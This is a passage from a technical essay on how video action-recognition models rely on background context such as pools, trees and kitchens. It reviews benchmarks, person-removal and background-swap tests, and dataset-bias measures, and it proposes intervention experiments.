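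The label on a somersault dive is incomplete rather than wrong, and Guo counts such cases separately. Of the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong, 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are what a test of difficulty should contain: images with one object, a correct label, and nothing that any of the models identifies correctly.

The study's two human relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, so one viewer's judgment is not enough to settle a disputed clip. Vision-language models are poor replacements for human viewers. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult images, one annotator who couldn't see the labels put the share of wrong labels at 10%, while the two models that Guo used as judges found 4.0% and missed most of the errors.

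Correcting labels may change a benchmark's overall results much less than it changes the reading of a single case. When Guo rescored models on part of another benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, against all the classes people had found in each image, the best model's accuracy moved by 1.0 point and the top ten models moved by up to two places. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* also reports that corrections left the ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 unchanged. It adds that larger models reproduce systematic labelling errors more than smaller ones do. A classifier trained on Kinetics might therefore predict "somersaulting" for poolside clips because it has learned how the benchmark labels them, and a higher score than ViCLIP-L's would not mean that it recognizes the somersault better.

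### When the setting is fair evidence

Even if sorting the clips shows that some of the "springboard diving" answers are correct, it is debatable whether a model should rely on the pool to reach them.

For some classes, the setting is part of what the label means. A jump into a pool requires a pool, and a model that ignored the water could not tell it from a jump onto a mattress. A somersault can happen anywhere, so a pool is good evidence for the two pool classes but no evidence against "somersaulting". It counts against "somersaulting" only because the benchmark ranks the classes against each other. A model that made a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class could report both the dive and the somersault.

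Context also helps when it is not part of an action's definition. R\*CNN, a 2015 system that recognised actions in photographs, became more accurate when it used a second image region in addition to the one containing the person. A nearby object can help identify the action when the person is small, blurred or half hidden. Later attempts to remove context from video classifiers often made them less accurate.

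People also use surroundings to recognize actions. *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which context guided people's attention and prior knowledge shaped what they perceived. Someone who sees a person walk to the end of a springboard expects a dive.

Relying on context is a problem because it gives the right answer only when actions happen in their usual places. When they don't, the model fails with no sign of error, since it can be just as confident about a somersault on the lawn beside the pool as about a dive from the springboard.

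### People and a model on cropped kitchen videos

People and models may depend on context to different degrees, even if both use it. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues compared them on 36 first-person videos from EPIC-Kitchens-100, averaging 2.35 seconds. They cut each video into four overlapping or adjoining corner crops and showed the crops online to a total of 4,360 people, who each typed a description of up to three words. When at least half of the viewers recognised the action in a crop, they cut that crop up again, and they continued until none of the smaller crops reached that level. The last recognisable crop contains roughly the least that people need to see.

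The model, Side4Video, was trained on 67,179 other clips from the same collection. Human recognition fell by 37.3 percentage points on average from the last recognisable crop to the smaller ones, while the model's confidence in the right verb rose by 3.7 points.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues chose the crops at the point where people stopped recognising the action, which made a sharp human drop inevitable, and they did not select crops this way for the model. The two numbers also measure different things, the share of viewers who were right and the confidence of one network. In the class-by-class figures, which use a threshold matched to human performance, the model lost confidence in 11 of 14 verb classes, by up to 19.4 points for "turn on".

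The researchers marked the hands performing the action, the objects they handled, and all other objects, then measured how much of each remained visible in each crop. Crops that took people from right to wrong removed an average of 24% of the handled object's original visible area. Crops that did the same to the model removed 14.4%, and crops where the model succeeded removed almost as much (13.7%). Losing sight of the handled object therefore explains little of the model's failures.

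The surrounding objects seem to matter more. Crops that turned a right answer into a wrong one removed 9.7% of these objects' visible area, compared with 5.9% for crops that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The difference is small, and surrounding objects tend to disappear along with colour, movement and other features, so it can't show that the objects themselves were decisive.

A clearer example is a video of someone putting something down. One crop left the hand and the handled object largely visible but removed 96% of the surrounding objects' area, and the model's prediction changed from "put" to "close". Another crop kept only 3% of the handled object and 0.6% of the hand but 79% of the surrounding objects, and the model still predicted "put". It is hard to see how the model could have recognised the action itself in the second crop. This example was hand-picked, though, and the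 study covers one model and one kind of place.

The researchers also cut the last recognisable crops into five blocks of time and shuffled the blocks. People still recognised 129 of 474 shuffled clips, while the model recognised 48. For washing, cutting and peeling, the model's confidence rose after shuffling in 60% of clips, compared with 26% for actions such as opening, closing and pouring. Washing looks much the same in any order, so a model loses little by ignoring the order. Ignoring it is a more serious fault for opening and closing, which differ mainly in direction.

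The model may still do well in the kitchens it was trained on by attending to sinks and worktops, because these will keep appearing with the same actions there. The strategy would start to fail in a kitchen with a different layout, or in a workshop with a sink.

### A test that depends on the use

Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on what the model is for. The cue is spurious if its link to the label will not hold where the model is used.

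Suppose, as an invented example, that 90 of every 100 benchmark clips with a person in the air above a pool show a dive. A model that always answers "diving" for these clips is right 90% of the time. It would do even better on an archive of diving competitions, where the pool would be a good cue. At a public pool where 40 of every 100 people in the air are diving and the rest are jumping, doing flips off the edge or being pushed in, the same model is right 40% of the time. The cue does no harm in an app that scores gymnasts in a gym, because no pool appears there.

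The test requires someone to label a sample of footage from the place where the model will be used. A hundred relevant clips would measure the 40% to within about 10 points, which is enough to distinguish it from 90%. The sample should also include the action without its usual setting, because divers practise somersaults over foam pits and trampolines, and a coach's software that relies on water as a cue would miss them.

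A model can have high average accuracy and still fail in the cases that matter most. Almost everyone who enters a swimming pool means to, so a safety system that treated every fall towards the water as a deliberate jump would be right nearly every time. But it would miss a person who had fainted at the edge.

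## Changing the video to test a suspected cue

The accuracy gaps in the tree, cart and pool cases come from comparing different groups of clips, so they show that a cue is associated with errors, but not that it causes them. To test whether trees cause the errors on swinging clips, researchers have to change only the trees in a clip and see whether the model's answer changes. They call this kind of change an intervention.

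An intervention also makes better use of a small class, because every clip serves as its own comparison. If *v*<sub>i</sub> is an original clip, *v*<sub>i</sub>′ its edited version and *s* the model's score for the suspected wrong label, the average effect of the edit on *N* clips is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[s(v_i') - s(v_i)\right]$$

Original and edited clips can also be paired to compare right and wrong answers. In an invented example, painting out the trees in 50 swinging clips corrects 10 answers and makes 2 correct ones wrong. If the edit had no systematic effect, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

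The edit itself can also affect the model's answer. Painting over a tree leaves a slightly blurred patch, and the model might respond to the blur. A control edit, which uses the same tool to paint over an equally large piece of wall or sky, helps separate the two effects. The tree matters only if removing it changes the answer more than the control edit does.

### Freezing a frame

The easiest change is to freeze the clip, as TRoVe already does, which takes one line of code. If the model's answer stays the same, the model did not need the movement, but the result doesn't show which part of the picture produced the answer.

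Li and colleagues changed the backgrounds before freezing the videos. They cut the people out of 10,190 Kinetics-400 validation clips, placed them on unrelated backgrounds, and made a frozen copy of each new clip from one random frame. A model that recognises the action in a frozen copy should be relying on the still figure. A small Video Swin Transformer, an ordinary trained classifier, got 74.0% of the normal validation clips right, 41.7% of the clips with new backgrounds and 18.2% of the frozen copies. Movement therefore more than doubled its accuracy on the clips with new backgrounds, but a still figure was enough for nearly one clip in five.

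Li and colleagues' summary score, contrasted accuracy, counts a clip only if the model recognises the action in the moving version but not in the frozen one. This is too strict for classes such as "playing violin", where a still can be legitimate evidence. UniFormerV2, a stronger classifier, recognised 69.2% of the moving figures and 44.4% of the frozen ones. It recognised far more of the moving figures than the small transformer did, but its contrasted accuracy was barely higher, at 27.1% against 25.9%. It is better to read the moving and frozen scores separately.

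### Removing the person

If a model still recognizes the action after the people are removed from a video, the surroundings were enough to identify it. *Enabling Detailed Action Recognition Evaluation Through Video Dataset Augmentation* (Chung, Wu and Russakovsky, 2022) automates this test with the Human-centric Analysis Toolkit (HAT). A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to people in each frame, and a second network replaces them with plausible background, a process called inpainting. Making all of HAT's edited versions of the Kinetics-400 validation set took 20 hours on 20 graphics cards, or a little over a minute of computing per original clip.

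The toolkit's first measure is the background-only ratio:

$$\mathrm{BOR} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the person removed}}{\text{accuracy on the original clips}}$$

Chung and colleagues ran 74 published models trained on Kinetics-400. The accuracy of one version of SlowFast fell from 78.1% to 56.1%, a ratio of 0.72, and the ratios for the other models were also around 0.7. They conclude that about 70% of the accuracy comes from outside the person.

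Accuracy doesn't divide neatly between the person and the surroundings, although that wording suggests it does. In a clip of an orchestra, the violinist's posture may be enough for the model to identify the action, and the stage and music stands may be enough too, so the model gives the same answer when either is removed.

An older experiment shows how much the result depends on what is removed along with the person. In *Mimetics*, Weinzaepfel and Rogez (2019) covered the whole rectangle around each person with grey, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 38.7%, or 52% of the original. When they covered everything outside the rectangles instead, it kept 61% of its original accuracy. HAT's corresponding figures are about 70% and 30%, so the surroundings seem more important than the person in HAT but less important in *Mimetics*. The models differ, but a likely reason is that HAT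 removes only the person's silhouette, which leaves objects such as a violin visible, while a rectangle usually covers them too.

### Removing the background

For the opposite test, HAT keeps the person and fills the rest of the frame with the average colour of the whole dataset. Each frame's own average colour would reveal too much about the scene. Green, for example, could suggest a sports field. All 74 models did badly on these clips, with accuracy around 20%.

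Li and colleagues got much higher scores when they put the people in front of random coloured stripes, with the small transformer recognising 44.8% of the clips. Differences in method could explain this. They combined a mask of the people with a mask of whatever stood out visually, which probably kept many held objects in view. They also discarded clips in which the figures were small, and they tested different classifiers. A score on background-free clips is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the masks.

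Li and colleagues also checked whether the action was still visible after the editing. Workers on Mechanical Turk watched each clip on one of its new backgrounds and answered whether the moving parts showed the labelled action. For 85% of the Kinetics clips, at least two of three workers said yes. Their task was easier than the classifier's, which was to choose among 400 classes. But the workers also saw clips with false labels, and Li and colleagues accepted only workers who judged at least 90% of those correctly. Unrecognisable clips therefore don't fully explain the classifiers' losses.

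### Pasting the person onto another background

A person on a plain grey field looks like nothing in the training data. HAT's action-swap videos are somewhat more natural. The toolkit takes a person from class A and pastes them onto the emptied background of a clip from class B. Two measures describe the answers:

$$\mathrm{SHAcc} = \frac{\text{clips that the model labels } A}{\text{all clips}} \qquad \mathrm{SBErr} = \frac{\text{clips that the model labels } B}{\text{all clips}}$$

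SHAcc stands for swap human accuracy and SBErr for swap background error. Chung and colleagues used only clips in which people fill 5% to 50% of every frame, so that both the person and the background were visible. This left 5,631 of 19,877 clips, and they made three versions of each.

On clips with randomly chosen backgrounds, the 74 models predicted the person's action 16.8% of the time on average, the background's action 29.5% of the time, and neither in the remaining 54%. Every model predicted the background's action more often than the person's.

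The toolkit also varies how much the two settings differ. A scene classifier estimates what kind of place each clip shows, and HAT uses these estimates to find classes with similar or very different surroundings. The table gives the results for the SlowFast version mentioned above.

| New background comes from | Person's action | Background's action |
|---|---|---|
| The same class | 69.6% | – |
| A class with similar surroundings | 29.2% | 29.4% |
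| A random other class | 18.2% | 33.6% |
| A class with very different surroundings | 15.4% | 40.0% |

The first row is a control, since these clips went through the same cutting, inpainting and pasting as the others. Accuracy is nearly 70%, so visible editing marks can't explain the fall to 18.2%. But the new background also supports the right answer, so the control doesn't show that the pasted person is recognisable. Pasting the same people into ordinary, uninformative rooms would help check that.

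The two measures can also rise together. One classifier named the person's action in 19.5% of clips and the action suggested by the background in 30.8%. A version first trained on a huge collection of social-media videos scored 25.3% and 32.1%. It gave fewer unrelated answers, but reporting only the first number would make it look less biased than it is.

The pointing game, an alternative that takes less work, maps the pixels that influenced the model's answer and checks whether the most influential one lies on the person. Chung and colleagues found that a class's score in this game depends mostly on how large the people are, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between SHAcc and person size was 0.41.

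Pasting can test a cue in the person as well as in the setting. The still figure that Li and colleagues pasted beside the moving person reduced accuracy much more on Kinetics-400 than on HMDB51. On Kinetics-400, the small transformer's accuracy fell from 44.8% to 25.3%. According to their supplement, the still figure did not overlap the moving one, so it can't have hidden the action. Pasting in a still figure with no recognisable action would show how much of the drop comes from distraction alone. When the classifier had to choose between only the two actions in the picture, it picked the moving person's 72.8% of the time.

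### CLIP, SigLIP2 and InternVL3

The 74 models in HAT were all trained classifiers. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested newer types of model on the action-swap videos. CLIP and SigLIP2 are contrastive models for still images, so they received only the middle frame of each clip. InternVL3 is a video question-answering model, meaning a language model that takes video frames as input and answers in words.

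To compare all three types, Zhou and colleagues turned the task into a multiple-choice question with five answers: the person's action, the background's action and three random Kinetics classes. SlowOnly, a trained classifier, is the baseline. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the background's share of the answers that matched either the person or the background.

| Model | Choices | Person's action | Background's action | Background's share |
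|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% | 69% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% | 78% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% | 83% |
| SlowOnly | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% | 61% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% | 65% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% | 70% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% | 55% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% | 51% |

With 400 choices, CLIP predicts the background's action less often than SlowOnly does, but this does not show that it is less biased. CLIP predicts an unrelated action for about 81% of the clips, and when it does predict one of the two actions, it favours the background's more strongly than SlowOnly does. InternVL3 has the best result in the table, and its larger version predicts the person's action almost as often as the background's.

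Using a larger model barely reduced background errors. From the 8-billion to the 78-billion-parameter version, the share of answers matching the person's action rose by 5.4 points, while the share matching the background fell by only 0.4. Most of the gain came from the larger model less often choosing the three random answers, which named actions that appeared nowhere in the clip.

As Zhou and colleagues gave InternVL3 more frames per clip, it named the person's action more often and the background's less often. This is fairly good evidence that movement or a changing posture helps, because only the number of frames changed. The result also makes the comparison with CLIP and SigLIP2 less fair, since those models were given a single frame. Chung and colleagues had found a similar tendency among trained classifiers. Versions of one design trained on 8, 5 and 3 frames had background-only ratios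 of 0.679, 0.683 and 0.694, but these differences are tiny.

The strength of CLIP's bias varied widely with the class that supplied the background. "Presenting weather forecast" was the most misleading, with CLIP giving that answer for 89.1% of the clips that had its backgrounds. The next highest rates were for "decorating the christmas tree" (75.4%), "cutting pineapple" (70.4%), "ice skating" (69.4%) and "cleaning toilet" (68.1%). Backgrounds from "dancing ballet", "playing clarinet" and "washing feet" caused no such errors. The percentages are consistent with roughly 50 clips per class, so the exact order means little.

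Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern by how distinctive the backgrounds are. A weather map appears in few other situations, while people play the clarinet in many places. This is plausible, but some of the "background" is an object that the person was using. For example, the pineapple remains on the table after HAT deletes the person cutting it. A rate of zero could also occur because the model hardly ever answers "playing clarinet" for any clip. The model's accuracy on ordinary clarinet clips would show which explanation is right.

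Zhou and colleagues tested only a handful of models, all from 2025 or earlier. Their results show that background bias extends beyond trained classifiers, but they don't show how strong it is in the best current systems.

### Collecting actions out of context

Real footage avoids editing marks, but it takes far more work. To build their dataset Mimetics, Weinzaepfel and Rogez looked for videos of people miming actions from Kinetics, such as bowling without a bowling ball. They searched YouTube in several languages for phrases with words like "miming", "imaginary" and "invisible", and watched hours of video when the searches found too little. Mimetics has 713 clips in 50 classes, about 14 per class. They made sure a human observer could recognise each action.

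Their classifier got 74.5% on Kinetics but only 8.6% on Mimetics. When footballers celebrated a goal by pretending to bowl, it predicted "shooting goal (soccer)". When someone pretended to play the piano on a table covered with a cloth, it predicted massaging a back, apparently because the table looked like a massage table. A network that used only features of people's poses did better on Mimetics (14.2%) but much worse on Kinetics (32.8%).

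Missing context seems to be only part of what makes mimed actions hard to recognise. Weinzaepfel and Rogez marked whether each clip contained a relevant object or scene. On the 584 clips with neither, the ordinary classifier got 4.5% right. Their figures imply that it got only about a quarter right on the other 129, far below its score on Kinetics. The classifier was also half as accurate on mime artists (4.9%) as on other people (9.8%). Mime artists exaggerate, for example by moving the whole head to show that they are reading a newspaper.

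Mimetics is still useful for checking synthetic tests. Chung and colleagues found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on Mimetics and its SHAcc, so action-swap videos seem to give much the same ranking of models as real clips.

Unusual places can be much less of a problem than missing objects. ARAS contains real clips of Kinetics actions in rare scenes, with the real objects present. The small transformer scored 41.7% on people pasted onto artificial backgrounds and 60.2% on ARAS. The two sets contain different clips, but the gap suggests that pasted videos exaggerate how often models will make errors in practice. A rare scene is also easier than a misleading one because it may not suggest a different action.

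*Learning from Failure* (2020) introduced a still-image counterpart called Biased Action Recognition, or BAR. It contains 2,595 photographs of six actions. The training images all show an action in its typical setting, and the test images show it elsewhere. *CosFairNet* (2024) lists the typical settings as a rock wall for climbing, underwater scenes for diving, a water surface for fishing, a paved track for racing, a playing field for throwing and the sky for vaulting. *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) gives the split as 1,941 training images and 654 test images.

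A simple network in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) scored 99.4% on the training images and 21.4% on the test images, where guessing would give about 17%. The paper attributes the gap to shortcuts from the background. But the network could also have memorised the 1,941 training images, and without a score on new photographs from the typical places, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the change of place. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (2024), a plain classifier scored 68.0% overall when 1% of the training images broke the usual pairing of action and place. It scored 75.5% on climbing and 52.6% on diving.

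The researchers also altered regions of the training images to find which ones changed the simple network's answer. For climbing, rock accounted for 46.2% of these changes and trees for 11.7%. A classifier can therefore learn to use trees as evidence of climbing even in a dataset whose intended cue is rock. BAR is less useful for studying the pool case because its "diving" takes place underwater.

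### Carrying an action over to new contexts

Another kind of test changes the contexts in the training videos. Abdullah, Claypoole and colleagues (2025), in *Punching Bag vs. Punching Person*, tested whether a model that has learned "punching" from people hitting a bag also recognises it when someone hits a person. They grouped 205 Kinetics-400 classes into 41 broad actions, then split the classes into two sets so that each broad action appeared in both sets but was represented by different classes. They trained each model on one set and checked whether it could name the broad action in the other.

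All 13 models became less accurate, by 19 to 33 percentage points. X-CLIP's accuracy, for example, fell from 92.7% in the known contexts to 61.5% in the new ones. That is still well above the 2.4% expected from guessing among 41 actions, so much of what the models had learned carried over.

The drop measures more than background bias, because the movement often changes along with the context. "Cleaning floor" and "cleaning gutters" share a verb, but people do them quite differently. Abdullah and colleagues also made a synthetic set in which cubes, spheres and other shapes perform simple movements against realistic backgrounds, with different shapes and backgrounds in each half. On this set, X-CLIP fell from 85.0% to 47.8%. The design rules out help from familiar objects and places, but the specific movements still differ between the halves.

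For climbing, one could train a model on "climbing ladder", "climbing a rope" and "rock climbing" under the single label "climbing", then test it on "climbing tree". A good score would show that the model can recognise climbing without having learned to associate it with trees. Testing it on swinging clips with trees in view would then show whether it still mistakes swinging for climbing without that association. Because this method requires training a new model, it can't show why an existing one such as VideoCLIP-XL makes its errors.

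### Faults in the edited clips

An edit can leave behind the cue it was supposed to remove. Fioresi and colleagues found this problem in the UCF101 version of the replaced-background test. Li and colleagues had cut out the people in UCF101 with rectangular boxes, so the clips labelled "Skiing" still showed snow around the skier. Fioresi and colleagues replaced the boxes with masks that follow the body closely, and checked every video by hand. A transformer without any training against bias scored 42.3% on the old clips and 18.8% on the new ones.

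The snow probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because a tight mask around the body may also remove the skis. A version that keeps the skis but removes the snow would separate their effects.

Li and colleagues had checked their backgrounds. They trained a simple classifier on scene features from the original videos and found that its accuracy dropped sharply on the edited ones, by a factor of about 50 for some of the UCF101 clips. But a classifier trained on whole scenes may fail on a small patch of snow that a stronger model can still use. A more direct check would be to show a model only the strip between the tight mask and the edge of the box. If the model can classify the action from that strip, the box still contains background cues to the action.

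Removing a person from a video can still reveal the action, because the hole has the person's shape. A flat grey cut-out of someone doing a handstand still shows a handstand, and it moves as the person moved. A grey rectangle hides the outline but not the person's size or path. Inpainting is better, but it can leave a blurred or flickering area with the same outline. Running the model on the masks alone, as white shapes on black, tests whether it can recognise the action from the hole. The editor also has to look for other traces of the person, such as a shadow, a splash or a moving swing.

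The HAT toolkit can't properly test the cart case because what it treats as background includes any object that a person is using. If it removed the child from a "pushing cart" clip, the toy cart would roll along by itself, and a model that answered "pushing cart" would appear to be relying on the background. If it pasted the child onto another scene, the clip would show a toddler walking with outstretched arms and no cart, but "pushing cart" would still count as the correct answer. Chung and colleagues acknowledge the issue and suggest that a box around the person would partly solve it, though the box would also include some of the original background.

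### A test for the trees

Viewers should first go through all 482 clips of "swinging on something" and pick out those in which trees stand behind the person but don't support the swing, leaving out any in which somebody also climbs. An inpainting tool then makes two edited versions of each remaining clip. The first replaces the trees with sky or buildings, and the second replaces an equally large part of the picture that contains no tree.

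The reverse edit adds trees to outdoor clips that have none. The control adds a hedge or a building of similar size, because any large object behind the person might change the model's prediction. The mask around the person must include the rope and the seat, or the edited clip will show someone floating in a sitting position.

For every version, the researcher records the model's similarity scores for "climbing tree" and "swinging on something", as well as its five highest-ranked classes.

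| Effect of removing the trees, compared with the control edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Climbing tree" falls, "swinging on something" stays the same | Trees count as evidence of climbing |
| "Swinging on something" rises, "climbing tree" stays the same | Trees weaken the model's evidence of swinging |
| Both scores stay the same | The rope, the posture or something else causes the error |

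If the first explanation is right, adding trees should also raise the score for "climbing tree". If only adding or only removing trees changes the score, that would be a reason to inspect the edited clips for faults. For the final answers, it is enough to count the clips that change between right and wrong. If 20 clips change, at least 15 must change in the same direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

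### A test for the toy cart

Filming new clips is more practical here than editing existing ones, because the child's hands are on the cart and any mask that separates them will damage one or the other. Several toddlers and several adults each push a toy cart and a small shopping cart across the same room, in front of a fixed camera. The toy cart needs an extendable handle so that the adults don't have to stoop, which would make the two groups differ in posture as well as age.

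These are the same four combinations of person and cart as in the synthetic audit proposed earlier. The clips of adults with the toy cart show whether the toy alone is enough to cause the error or whether a child must also be present.

Toddlers also walk differently from adults, so the design can't completely separate a child's appearance from a child's movement. Testing frozen copies of the same clips would help, because if the model prefers "crawling baby" just as strongly when nothing moves, the toddler's gait isn't the reason.

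The fixed camera also lets an editor remove the toddler or the cart without inpainting, because a few seconds of the empty room show exactly what is behind them. A clip of the toddler standing without the cart would show how much of the "crawling baby" score remains.

### A test for the pool

In the pool case, changing the background can change the correct answer. A person turning over in mid-air in a gym is doing a somersault, but the same person above water is probably diving. ViCLIP-L may therefore be right to change its answer after such an edit.

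The edited clips must therefore still show somersaults. Forward rolls and standing flips filmed on a gym floor are suitable if the editor pastes the person onto the tiles beside a pool and keeps the landing in view. A control version uses a similar terrace without a pool. People who don't know the label or the purpose of the test should then name the action in every clip, and any clip they call a dive must be left out. If ViCLIP-L predicts "springboard diving" more often for the remaining poolside versions than for the control versions, the pool is misleading it.

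The opposite test is to trim real springboard clips so that they end before the take-off, then compare ViCLIP-L's scores for "springboard diving" on the trimmed and full clips. Both versions should contain eight frames. If the score is just as high when the person is still standing on the board, ViCLIP-L hasn't used the dive to recognise diving, even where its answer for the full clip was correct.

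## How far whole benchmarks can be answered from context

A pool or a tree may mislead a model on a few clips and help it on many others. To measure how much context helps, researchers build a classifier that receives only part of the evidence, such as the objects in view, and count the clips it gets right. If objects alone are enough to classify half of a benchmark's clips, a model's accuracy on those clips cannot show whether it recognises movement.

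A high count weakens any claim that a better score on the benchmark means better recognition of actions. The count is not an error rate, though, because objects can be legitimate evidence of an action.

### A measure of representation bias

Li, Li and Vasconcelos (2018), in *RESOUND*, proposed the measure that later work builds on. They use the word "representation" for any way of encoding a video, such as a record of the objects in single frames. A dataset *D* is biased towards a representation *φ* if a classifier that uses nothing else does well on it:

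$$B(D, \phi) = \log \frac{M(D, \phi)}{M_{\text{rnd}}}$$

Here *M*(*D*, *φ*) is the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only *φ*, and *M*<sub>rnd</sub> is the accuracy of random guessing. A bias of 0 means the representation is no better than chance. The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but the results fit the natural logarithm, under which each doubling of accuracy adds 0.69 to the bias.

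Li and colleagues could not try every possible classifier, so they used one for each representation. They took three versions of ResNet-50, a standard image network: one trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, one 365 kinds of scene, and one 204 attributes of people. For every frame, they recorded the 2,048 numbers in the network's second-to-last layer and trained a linear classifier to predict the action from them. At test time, they averaged its predictions over 25 frames of each clip.

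The table gives the three biases for eight datasets. The last column converts the object bias back into accuracy.

| Dataset | Classes | Objects | Scenes | People | Accuracy from object features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 6 | 1.47 | 1.39 | 1.47 | 72% |
| Hollywood2 | 10 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.64 | 54% |
| HMDB51 | 51 | 3.16 | 2.92 | 2.98 | 46% |
| UCF101 | 101 | 4.33 | 4.09 | 4.23 | 75% |
| ActivityNet | 200 | 3.69 | 3.37 | 3.49 | 20% |
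| Kinetics | 400 | 4.51 | 3.96 | 4.31 | 23% |
| Charades | 157 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2.04 | 5% |
| Diving48 | 48 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 1.44 | 9% |

Kinetics has the highest object bias, yet the object features classified only 23% of its clips correctly, compared with 75% for UCF101. Object bias is the logarithm of the ratio of this accuracy to chance accuracy, so a dataset with many classes can have a high bias even when the accuracy is low. KTH and Diving48 have almost the same object bias, although their accuracies are 72% and 9%. Li and colleagues noticed that bias tends to rise with the number of classes and took this as a warning about larger datasets. Some of the rise comes from the formula itself, because the highest possible bias is the logarithm of the number of classes, or 1.8 for KTH and 6.0 for Kinetics. Accuracy is therefore a better measure of how much of a benchmark score can come from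 objects.

For Kinetics, 23% is probably a low estimate, because the definition requires the best classifier and these networks' features were not fine-tuned on Kinetics. The colour stream of the original two-stream network, whose features were fine-tuned on Kinetics, reached 56.0% from single frames, though it could also use posture.

The biases in the three columns are also hard to separate. Their values are close within each dataset, and Li and colleagues suggest that they depend on one another. This is probably because a network trained to recognise objects also encodes much about the background and the people, since nothing in its training removes that information. "Scene bias" here means bias towards features from a scene network, which may also encode objects such as violins.

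### Diving48

Li and colleagues also built Diving48, a dataset in which the setting reveals as little as possible about the action. Every clip shows a competitive dive, so the board, the water, the spectators and the swimsuits look much the same in all 48 classes. The classes come from the sport's rules, which define a dive by its take-off, the number of somersaults and twists, and the position of the body in flight. Some pairs of classes differ only in the number of somersaults.

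The videos in Diving48 came from major competitions. Workers on Mechanical Turk copied the type of dive from the information board shown before each dive, and marked where the dive began and ended. This produced 18,404 clips, 2,337 of them for testing. The labels follow a fixed definition, so Diving48 avoids the overlapping classes that complicate the pool case in Kinetics.

The object features classified 9% of the clips correctly, compared with 2% for guessing. Some of that difference may come from how often each dive occurs rather than from what the clips look like. If certain dives are more common in competitions, a classifier that always predicts the most common one will also beat 2%.

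A network trained on Diving48 to classify single colour frames did better, with 16.8%. The paper defines bias using the best classifier, so the bias towards still frames as a whole is at least 2.1. A still can show whether the diver's body is tucked or straight, and the flight position is part of what defines the class, so this bias isn't necessarily a flaw.

A 3D network scored higher on Diving48 when given longer stretches of video: 11.5% with 8 frames, 16.4% with 16, 21.0% with 32 and 27.6% with 64, the best result in the 2018 paper. This is fairly good evidence that following a movement over time helps a model on Diving48, although a longer input is also more likely to contain the decisive moment.

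Diving48 cannot show whether a pool misleads a model, because every clip shows a pool and every answer is a dive. A model could score very well on it and still label a somersault on the poolside tiles "springboard diving".

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce bias by choosing classes from existing datasets that share a setting. They chose "hanging wallpaper", "installing carpet" and "painting" from ActivityNet. The three classes they chose from Kinetics had an object bias of 0.41, compared with an average of 1.00 for three random classes. These values correspond to accuracies of about 50% and 91%, where guessing gives 33%. They stopped at three classes because an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical. Researchers can also choose classes by hand to address a particular cue, for example by testing a model only on Kinetics classes in which trees are common.

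### Classifying a clip from words

Objects are easier to separate from everything else in text than in a network's features. In *Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions*, Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to describe eight frames of each clip. A language model then extracted a list of visible objects from each description and, separately, the activities. It then removed the objects from the activities to leave only verbs, so "playing a guitar" would become something like "playing".

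Shvetsova and colleagues classified clips from their object lists in two ways. In the zero-shot version, they used a text-embedding model to turn each list and the class names into vectors, then picked the closest name. This version relies on general associations, such as pianos with playing the piano, and they call its accuracy "common sense bias". For the second version, they trained a linear classifier on the object lists and labels of the benchmark's own training clips. It can also learn accidental links, for example that clips of people putting on make-up often have flowers in the background, and they call its accuracy "dataset bias".

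| Benchmark | Objects, zero-shot | Activities, zero-shot | Verbs, zero-shot | Objects, trained | Verbs, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 63.3% | 67.4% | 50.8% | 80.3% | 73.5% |
| Kinetics-400 | 45.9% | 45.2% | 24.8% | about 60% | 42.2% |
| Kinetics-600 | 41.8% | 41.4% | 21.4% | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Kinetics-700 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 17.6% | 52.3% | 34.9% |
| Moments in Time | 21.0% | 21.0% | 16.2% | 27.8% | 22.9% |
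| Something-Something V2 | 5.3% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 13.6% | 12.2% |

A list of objects is therefore enough to classify about 60% of Kinetics-400 clips, far more than the 23% in *RESOUND*. Activity descriptions do no better than object lists, and their accuracy drops by nearly half when the nouns are removed. On Kinetics, activity descriptions seem to help mostly by naming the object someone is using.

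The vision-language model saw one still at a time, so it guessed its verbs from posture and objects. A good description of the movement itself might do much better, so the verb column does not show that movement contributes little.

Single frames are least useful on Something-Something V2, whose designers intended them to be useless, but the trained object classifier still reached 13.6% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for guessing.

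The same descriptions indicate how much the number and order of frames matter. With full descriptions instead of object lists, the middle frame alone gave 39.7% on Kinetics-400, averaging all eight frames without regard to order gave 46.6%, and using all eight in order gave 48.0%. The best single frame did as well as all eight together, but the researchers chose it using the correct answer, which a real classifier doesn't have.

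How far to trust these numbers depends on whether the lists contain only objects. Seven people checked 761 listed objects against 100 frames from UCF101 and confirmed 87.6% of them. A closer look at the rest put the rate of invented objects at 6%. But the check doesn't cover object names that reveal the action, such as "diver" for a person or "boxing ring" for a stretch of floor. The vision-language model sees the whole picture, so recognising the action may affect how it names things. Shvetsova and colleagues released the descriptions, so anyone could remove the words that name an action and repeat the classification.

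### What remains when the easy clips are gone

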